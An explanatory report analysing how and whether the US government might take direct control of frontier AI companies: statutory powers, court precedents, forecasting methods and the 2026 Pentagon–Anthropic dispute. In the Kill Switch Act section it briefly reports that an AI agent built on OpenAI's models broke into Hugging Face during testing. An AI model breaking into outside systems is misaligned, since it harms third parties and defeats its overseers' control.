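# Forecasting whether and when the US government would take direct control of leading AI companies

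## What direct government intervention means

Direct government intervention in the AI industry is government action that decides what a particular AI company does or who runs it. The term excludes rules that apply equally to all companies. In the United States, the question of intervention concerns the handful of companies that train the most capable general AI models, known as frontier AI companies. Their models increasingly matter for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning, and researchers and officials have begun to ask whether, and for how long, the government will let these companies run themselves.

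The odds of nationalization depend unusually heavily on how the word is defined, and writers looking at much the same events define it differently. This accounts for a good part of their disagreement about the odds. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks it unlikely that most democracies would seize OpenAI or Anthropic, but counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchasing as the beginning of nationalization, and so concludes that it has already started. The headline of Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) applies the word to government shareholdings. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure as the extreme end of a continuum, and places the United States well along it but not close to that end.

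### The companies and the government bodies

OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both released in 2026. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut*. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta owns Facebook, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Their suppliers include Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power.

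The Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) buys AI systems and can shut suppliers out. In March 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from some or all government systems and contracts. Anthropic had won one court challenge and lost another by the time *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) was published. The Department of Commerce administers most export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models with the companies' cooperation. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses frontier models and also assesses their dangers. Congress writes the statutes. The White House recently added a "Super Intelligence Force", and President Trump announced its head in October, according to *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly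 created 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Chen, 2026).

### A ladder of control

Government influence over a company comes in degrees. The rungs below run roughly from the least control to the most.

1. General regulation: the same rules for every company of a kind. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.
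2. Voluntary commitments: promises without legal force. On 29 September 2026 the leading labs signed an accord at the White House to "self-police", as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) recounts.
3. Contract terms: conditions that the government sets as a customer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists agreements of May 2026 under which eight AI companies deploy their systems on the military's classified networks.
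4. Minority shares: part-ownership without a majority. The Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.
5. Compelled orders: a legal instruction to one company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order of 12 June to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models.
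6. Veto rights or approved executives: a say over the company's own decisions. In 2025 the government took a golden share in US Steel, a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions whatever its size.
7. Majority ownership: more than half of the company. The US Treasury held about 60% of General Motors after the carmaker's 2009 bankruptcy.
8. A government-led project: the state directs the building of the technology. In the Manhattan Project the US Army oversaw the making of the atomic bomb.

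By early December 2026, the US government had reached the fifth rung with a frontier AI company, through the June order to Anthropic. It had taken minority shares and a veto right in other industries, but the holdings CBS News describes include no frontier AI company. No government action reported by then amounted to majority ownership of a frontier AI company, or to a state project to build frontier models in place of the companies.

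Direct intervention clearly includes orders to a single company and excludes rules for the whole industry. Contracts and shareholdings may or may not count, depending on how much control they give the government. A contract that sets a price for a service leaves the company in control of its own decisions, but a contract the company depends on may give the government control over how it trains and releases its models. A shareholding without votes changes little except who receives the profits.

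A government can also take stronger measures before it adopts general regulation. When the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic in June, there was almost no general regulation of AI companies, and Congress had passed no general statute on the release of frontier models. At the end of November, according to Ya Libnan, Amodei was still asking Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training or releases. Anyone who expected general regulation to come first, and took its absence as a sign that stronger measures were far off, would have failed to predict the June order.

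Promises and orders are also harder to tell apart than the list suggests. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI was limiting its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government had asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Altman wrote that this was not quite the process his company thought optimal. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico account cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). A company is under more pressure to agree to a request when a competitor has just received an order. A forecast question that requires a formal legal instruction would count the Anthropic case but not the OpenAI one, though in both the government changed who could use a new model.

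### Takeover, compulsion and a state project

"The government takes control of AI" can mean three different things. The government might take over an existing company, either by acquiring a majority of it or by gaining comprehensive control of its staff, research and products. It might compel a company to act while leaving it in private hands. Or it might build its own project that overtakes or absorbs the companies. Buying a company requires a great deal of money. Compelling one requires legal authority that courts will uphold, and a state project requires researchers, chips and electricity that the companies now hold.

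*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the project as a separate scenario, the "US National Project", in which the government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. In the "Light-Touch" scenario, private companies continue developing AI with limited government interference. Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, so they doubt that the light-touch approach can last. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios and favour neither of these two. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI development.

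One research question they leave open is how a centralised project would bring in the existing private ones. It might hire away the researchers, sign contracts for the models and data centres, or merge the companies into a single body. Only a merger would necessarily change the companies' ownership. The government could therefore run the most advanced AI programme in the country without any shares in OpenAI or Anthropic changing hands.

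Combining these events into a single probability misleads readers. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 40% chance to another compelled order by 2030, 5% to a majority takeover and 6% to a state project. The chance of at least one is then between 40%, if the two rarer events happen only if an order does too, and 51%, if no two of the three ever occur together. A headline that put "government control of AI" at 45% would fit those estimates, but most readers would picture a seizure, which the forecaster considers only 5% likely.

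### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Deric Cheng, of the research group Convergence Analysis, gave the name "soft nationalization" to piecemeal government control. He was arguing against the expectation, which former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner had popularized, that the government would gather frontier AI research into something like a new Manhattan Project.

Cheng infers from three premises that the US government will exert more and more control over private American AI labs as security concerns arise. The first premise is that these labs lead the field and will be among the first to build AI with transformative abilities. The second is that such AI will affect national security and the balance of power between states. The third is that the government regards military and technological superiority as a top priority, so it will not let a technology this important develop beyond its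 influence.

Cheng lists thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from light oversight to something close to command. They cover the management of the labs, limits on development and on customers, the allocation of computing power, personnel, the secrecy of research, cybersecurity, and shareholdings and taxes. His central claim is that the government can meet its security needs in nearly all scenarios by combining these levers. For instance, if it fears that China will obtain a model, it can restrict the lab's customers, vet its staff and tighten data centre security without owning the lab.

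Cheng treats total nationalization as a last resort, partly for ideological reasons. American policymakers credit private competition with the country's lead, and they would have to abandon that belief to nationalize the companies. He also sees practical obstacles. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when he wrote, their AI labs were closely integrated with their other businesses, and a forced separation would hurt shareholders and provoke lawsuits. He does not rule out a takeover. In the most severe of his three illustrative scenarios, set in 2035, the government fully acquires a biotech startup whose AI methods make it easy to design lethal viruses, though a startup would be far easier to buy than Alphabet.

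Events have mostly supported this account. The June order to Anthropic was a restriction on customers, one of the levers on Cheng's list, and buying a company outright has become more expensive. At Anthropic's offer price, a bare majority of its shares would cost more than $750 billion. A February count cited by CBS News put the government's commitments to all its company stakes at about $10 billion. One of Cheng's supporting claims is less well supported. He expected Washington to avoid measures that hold back American AI unless rivals such as China agreed to similar limits, but in June it took a leading American model off the market without such an agreement, though only for eighteen days.

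The main objection is that Cheng's obstacles hold only in ordinary politics. If the president and Congress came to believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was near and dangerous, they could change the law and find the money, and the result would be full nationalization or something hard to distinguish from it. Defenders of the account reply that officials' concern will grow over perhaps three to five years. During that time officials will try the partial measures, and whether they go further will depend on how well those work. This seems right about the likely order of events, but it depends on AI progress being slow enough to allow those years.

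Soft nationalization is also hard to forecast because almost any new government measure fits the description. This makes the theory hard to refute and leaves no definite date at which soft nationalization has happened. A forecaster would have to specify which levers count and how many must be in use.

### Owning a company and controlling it

Cheng's argument rests on a distinction between ownership and control, and 2026 provided examples of each without the other. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, holds Anthropic shares worth about $15 billion at the offer price, roughly 1% of the company. This gives Singapore a claim on Anthropic's profits, but a holding of that size does not let it decide who may use Claude. In June, the US Commerce Department restricted who could use Claude by sending a letter. Because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's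 own employees, the company switched the two models off for all customers.

The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but the government kept some influence over Anthropic. Sobhan reported that the company had agreed to cooperate on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Bove adds that Anthropic promised federal authorities access to new models before release.

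At Nvidia, the government intervened in personnel rather than products. The White House played what CBS News calls an instrumental role in reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive, while the president was still weighing whether the government should buy a stake in the company.

The government could also own part of an AI company without controlling it. Altman has suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Kalash would keep any public stake passive by holding it in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes and preferably no board seats. A majority stake, however, normally brings the power to appoint the board.

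The Cairo Review divides control of a model into custody, access, authority over its release, and the final decision when company and government disagree. A government may care much more about some of these than others. Cheng expects the US government to want command over cyber operations, weapons and anything that could reach China, and to take much less interest in how a company sells writing assistants to offices. Shareholdings are the easiest form of control to observe because they require filings. Influence over release dates can develop through phone calls and leave little public trace, so it is harder to forecast and to check afterwards.

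### Reference classes, base rates and hazard rates

After defining the event, a forecaster needs a starting probability, usually based on history. A reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster considers similar enough to be informative. The base rate is how often the event happened within that set. For example, if the government took over 3 of 60 comparable companies, the base rate is 5%.

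Choosing the reference class is difficult. As of 11 June 2026, Washington had never, as far as anyone knew, used export controls against a particular frontier model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the next day's order as the first known case. A forecaster who counted only such cases would have found a base rate of zero, but a few years of history was weak evidence that the chance was zero. A broader class, such as every occasion on which the Commerce Department had restricted one firm's technology, would have produced a higher base rate but included technologies less similar to AI models.

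Forecasting when an event will happen requires a hazard rate, the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard h, the chance that the event happens within n years is 1 − (1 − h)^n. A hazard of 2% a year gives about 18% over ten years. Adding the yearly hazards would give 20%, which is slightly too high because each year's 2% applies only if the event has not already happened.

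The hazard can change from year to year. If it doubled each year from 1% to 16%, the total chance over the five years would be about 28%, and nearly half of that would fall in the final year. Cheng views total nationalization as a last resort, which implies that the hazard would stay low as long as partial measures give the government what it wants and be much higher in the years after they fail.

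## The legal powers a president could use

No federal statute specifically authorizes the president to take over an AI company. Existing statutes do authorize narrower measures, such as moving the government's own orders to the front of a company's queue, excluding the company from government work, restricting its foreign users, or keeping an invention secret. Most of these measures take effect within days or weeks and need no vote in Congress. Seizing a whole company would probably require a new act of Congress, and the owners could claim compensation.

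### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, early in the Korean War, to steer private industry towards military production. The original act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Three titles remain: Title I covers priority contracts, Title III covers funding, and Title VII includes information gathering.

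Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the government can require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of other customers' work. The president need only deem the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and nobody outside the executive branch has to agree. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Before using this power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market.

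A company can reject an order on grounds listed in Commerce Department regulations, such as not supplying the item ordered. It can also ask a court to rule that the order exceeds what the statute allows. Wilful refusal is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A trillion-dollar company would worry more about a court injunction than about the fine.

Title III lets the president use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to support production that he or she determines to be essential to national defence. A company can decline the money, so it has little to challenge in court, and any control the government gains comes from the conditions it attaches. The government must notify Congress before it makes loans above $50 million in total, though the president can waive this in a declared emergency. Purchases and subsidies above that sum normally need an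 act of Congress. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony when it needs the information to administer the act. President Biden relied on the DPA in his 2023 order, which made developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the order never required companies to run any particular test. A company can object that a demand has too little to do with defence production, but courts usually give agencies latitude when they request information.

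Title VII also allows competitors to make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law. President Trump used this provision for munitions in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war*. AI companies could use it to coordinate on security if the government sponsored an agreement.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them, and it has lately done so for a few months at a time. The Defense Production Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress did not extend it until November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). That extension ran only to 30 January 2026, and the next ran to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The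 Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft for the stopgap funding law, moves the date to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the funding law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the signed law kept the draft's date, the priority, funding and information powers will lapse then unless Congress acts again. The act's sections on voluntary agreements, reviews of foreign investment and legal protection for companies that obey orders do not expire.

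In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would renew the act until September 2031 and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president declares national emergencies himself, so this would limit him less than it appears to. The bill had no Senate companion in August. The annual defence bill could extend the act instead, but Congress had still not settled that bill on 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

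### Retraining or handing over a model

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's restrictions on use. Whether Title I of the DPA authorizes such an order depends on exactly what the government demands.

A demand for faster delivery of a model the company already sells is an ordinary priority order. The government would find it harder to justify demanding the same model without the company's usage policy, because the regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The government might go further and demand that the company retrain the model to remove its refusals, or hand over the weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone with enough hardware could use to run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models but keep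 the weights, so they could object that they do not supply what the government is ordering.

In response, the government would cite the statute's definitions. "Materials" include technical information, and "services" include any effort needed to develop a critical technology item, which fairly describes retraining. The Commerce Department wrote the regulations and can amend them. A company that already builds special government versions of its models, as Anthropic does, would also struggle to claim that it never adapts a model for a customer.

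A company could argue in response that its choices about what a model will and will not say are speech protected by the First Amendment. It could also argue that since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress for agency actions of vast economic and political significance, and that a 1950 law about production priorities does not clearly authorize the government to redesign an AI system.

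No court has settled what the government can order AI companies to do under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Title I very likely covers orders for faster delivery and probably does not cover orders for the weights of a model whose owner has never sold them. Orders to retrain a model fall somewhere between the two. The act excludes contracts of employment, so even if the government could order a company to retrain a model, it could not order the company's researchers to stay and do the work.

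### Supply-chain designations

Two statutes allow a supply-chain risk designation. One applies to the Defense Department's national security systems, and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers procurement across the government. Both apply when there is a risk of sabotage or subversion through a supplier's products. The defence statute requires that the risk come from an adversary, while the 2018 act covers sabotage by any person. Under the defence statute, the secretary must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also notify committees of Congress but does not need congressional approval.

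The government can then keep the supplier out of covered contracts and subcontracts. It cannot order the supplier to change its product, and it cannot stop private firms from using the product in their private business. The pressure is therefore commercial and depends on how much of the supplier's revenue comes from the government and its contractors.

A company designated under the 2018 act normally receives notice and has 30 days to respond, although an agency can act first in urgent cases. The company can then petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The defence statute offers less opportunity for review. Under either statute, the company's best argument is probably that a dispute over contract terms is different from a risk of sabotage. Anthropic has had one win and one loss in court, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which statute the government uses.

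### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies when the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. For example, he could freeze a foreign investor's shares in an AI company or forbid dealings with particular foreign customers. In January 2021 President Trump used the act to start work on a rule that would make American cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers.

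Congress can end the emergency only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A court challenge by a company would be more likely to succeed. The act exempts informational materials, and a company could argue that this covers the text a model produces. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that a majority will not read new powers into it.

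The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a poor basis for a takeover. It allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack. The government could try to use a foreign shareholding, such as GIC's 1% of Anthropic, to take control of the company, but it would have to persuade a court that a small foreign interest justifies controlling an American business.

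### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export technology that it considers important to national security or foreign policy. It can do this without issuing a general rule, by sending one company a letter saying that a particular item now needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so the department can restrict which of a company's employees, as well as which customers, have access to it.

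These decisions need no prior approval from Congress or a court, and a company has few ways to challenge them afterwards. The 2018 act exempts them from most of the usual rules for judicial review of agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department has plainly exceeded its authority. But a wilful violation in the meantime carries penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, so most companies will comply first and then negotiate.

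Export controls give the government more power over who may use a model than over what a company builds. An American company training a model with American staff for American customers exports nothing. But frontier AI companies employ many foreign researchers and sell worldwide, so few could limit themselves to American staff and customers without great damage.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone files a patent application. If a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation for damage the order causes.

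About 6,000 secrecy orders on patent applications were in force under the Invention Secrecy Act in the early 2020s, but the act gives the government little control over AI companies. These companies protect their most valuable methods mainly as trade secrets, and the act doesn't cover a method that never appears in a patent application. The president also cannot simply classify a company's research, because the government's own rules limit classification to information that it owns or controls, or that was produced for it. The government has a much firmer basis for imposing secrecy on a company that does classified work under contract.

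### Control of computing power

The government could stop private companies from training frontier models while leaving their ownership unchanged. Training a frontier model requires a very large number of advanced chips working together, and only a few companies operate sites big enough. A president who had set up a government AI project could declare this computing power scarce and essential to national defence, then use priority and allocation orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA) to reserve it for the project. OpenAI, for example, would keep its owners, staff and existing models but would lack the computing power to train its next frontier model.

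Hastings-Woodhouse describes this as a possible "de-facto ban" on frontier training outside a government project. Her paper assumes such a project exists and takes no position on whether it is likely. She writes that the DPA's wording appears to allow the measure, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

To control a civilian market under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president must first make two findings. Chips are scarce enough to make the first finding plausible, and judges tend to defer to presidents on national defence needs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set a modest precedent in April 2020, when it used the allocation power to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. Reserving most of the country's AI data centres would be a far larger intervention, and the companies could argue that the government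 was using a law about supplying the military to ban an activity that Congress had never banned. That argument would be strong if the reserved chips sat idle, but much weaker if a government project was using them.

### The steel seizure case

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading Supreme Court decision on whether a president can seize private companies on his own authority. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed and ran the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued, and on 2 June, eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government.

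Justice Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to act must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman's seizure. Two statutes, including the DPA as it then stood, did allow seizures, but the government had not met their conditions and considered the DPA's procedure too slow. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize companies in labour disputes. The president's role as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep domestic factories running.

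Justice Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

- **Authorized by Congress.** The president has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate, and a court will rarely stop him.
- **Congress is silent.** The president has only his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority. The result is likely to depend on events.
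- **Against the will of Congress.** The president has only his own powers minus whatever Congress controls, and his position is at its weakest.

Jackson placed the steel seizure among actions against the will of Congress, since Congress had laid down other procedures and Truman had bypassed them.

The president would be in the strongest legal position if Congress passed an act authorizing the seizure of a frontier AI company. The company could still demand compensation and raise due process or free speech claims. If the act named one company, that company would also invoke the ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish a named party without a trial. These claims would be more likely to change the terms of a takeover than to prevent it.

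Without a new act, the government would argue that Congress has been silent about AI companies. The companies would reply that Congress has already addressed seizures by letting the DPA's requisition power lapse, limiting confiscation under the emergency powers act to the property of foreign attackers, and giving the president contracts, loans and licences to work with. Truman lost on similar reasoning, and a court would probably adopt it here.

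The government's better argument rests on two older statutes that still let it take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. One is part of the Military Selective Service Act, and the other applies in war or when war is imminent. Congress wrote both with factories in mind, so a court would have to decide whether a data centre is a plant and whether a model is the kind of product the statutes cover. If the court answered yes to both, the seizure would count as authorized by Congress without a new vote. Courts have also been more lenient in foreign crises. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, partly because Congress had long accepted similar presidential settlements.

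A court could return the steel mills that Truman seized in 1952 to their owners intact. If the government held an AI company for the same eight weeks, it would have time to copy the company's weights and research records, and a court order to return them would do little to restore the company's exclusive control. A president who expected to lose in court might therefore still gain most of what he wanted.

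### Just compensation

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, even when Congress has authorized the taking. Compensation is usually the property's fair market value on the date of the taking, and the owner normally sues for it afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims. The amendment therefore makes a lawful takeover expensive and politically difficult to pay for, but it does not let the owner block one.

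A forced handover of weights would probably require payment too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The weights would be hard to value, because a company that loses exclusive control of its best model may lose most of its worth even if the government takes nothing else.

Orders that restrict a business without taking anything are much cheaper for the government. Courts weigh the owner's loss, the investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and often find that the government owes nothing. During the Second World War the government closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that it did not have to compensate the owners.

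*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) is an even closer precedent for requisitioning computing power. Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Court held that the government had not taken Omnia's property, even though Omnia lost the benefit of its contract. By the same reasoning, if the government reserved a cloud provider's data centres, it would pay the provider but might owe nothing to the AI company renting them.

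### The AI Kill Switch Act

None of the existing powers clearly lets the government order a company to switch off an AI system because the system is dangerous. A House bill, H.R. 9917, would create that power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

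The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. The bill covers a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The trigger is a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

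A company would have to report such an incident within 15 days. The secretary of homeland security could then order it to slow or shut down the system, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A year of defiance would cost at most $7.3 billion, about 0.5% of Anthropic's value at its listing. The company would presumably contest the order in court while the fines accumulated.

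The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to third parties, while the breach began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply earlier, letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators discussed a power to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that those talks had stalled.

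On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, endorsed the idea of a kill switch in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. If the bill does not pass by then, Lieu will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers and he will belong to the House leadership. President Trump is the larger obstacle. He has said that existing authorities are adequate, which suggests that he would not sign new AI rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

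If the bill passed, it would weaken the case for a seizure under Jackson's scheme, because Congress would have considered dangerous AI systems and chosen a shutdown order as the remedy. A president who then seized the company would be easier to accuse of bypassing Congress.

### Speed and degree of control

The table lists the powers from fastest to slowest. The times are rough estimates based on the procedures involved. The control ranking runs from 1 (the most control over a company) to 11 (the least).

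| Power | Time to take effect | Control | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure without a new act | Hours, until a court intervenes | 2 | Everything, perhaps for weeks |
| Export-control letter | Hours to days | 5 | Who may use or work on a model |
| Emergency economic powers | Days | 7 | Foreign money and customers |
| DPA priority order | Days to weeks | 6 | Whose work comes first, perhaps on what terms |
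| DPA information demand | Weeks | 11 | Disclosure to the government |
| Supply-chain designation | Weeks, or days if urgent | 8 | Access to government business |
| DPA allocation of computing power | Weeks to months | 3 | Whether the company can train large models |
| Secrecy order | Months | 10 | Publication of a patentable invention |
| DPA funding | Months | 9 | Whatever the company accepts as a condition |
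| Shutdown order under H.R. 9917 | Months after enactment, then days | 4 | Whether one system keeps running |
| Seizure under a new act | Months, or weeks in a crisis | 1 | Everything |

A president in a hurry would probably begin with an export-control letter, which is quick, hard to challenge and has a precedent. If he wanted to direct the development of AI, controlling computing power would give him more influence than any other measure short of seizure. The orders would go to a handful of chipmakers and data centre operators, and the government might owe the AI companies no compensation. Ownership would not change, so a forecaster who tracked only ownership would miss the intervention.

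## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a test of compulsion

In 2026 the US government twice used legal powers against a single frontier AI company, both times Anthropic. In February the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on military use, then designated the company a supply-chain risk instead. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two newest models.

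### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

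In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. Amodei defended those two by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, which meant Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a rule that covered all AI suppliers.

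Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who should decide which uses were allowed. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that the military would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception.

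Anthropic had little practical power over the military. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already installed on the Pentagon's systems. But it could train new refusals into the next version before delivering it, and the government later made this possibility its main argument in court.

### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

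At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other heavy users. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

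OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It did not insist on the limits Anthropic had sought. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a technical "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. With another supplier available, the Pentagon had much less reason to force Anthropic to keep selling.

The designation was also easier to carry out than a DPA order. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic through his own department's paperwork. A DPA order might have removed the two limits from the contract, but it is unsettled whether the act could also compel Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove any refusals trained into it.

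### Two courts and two designations

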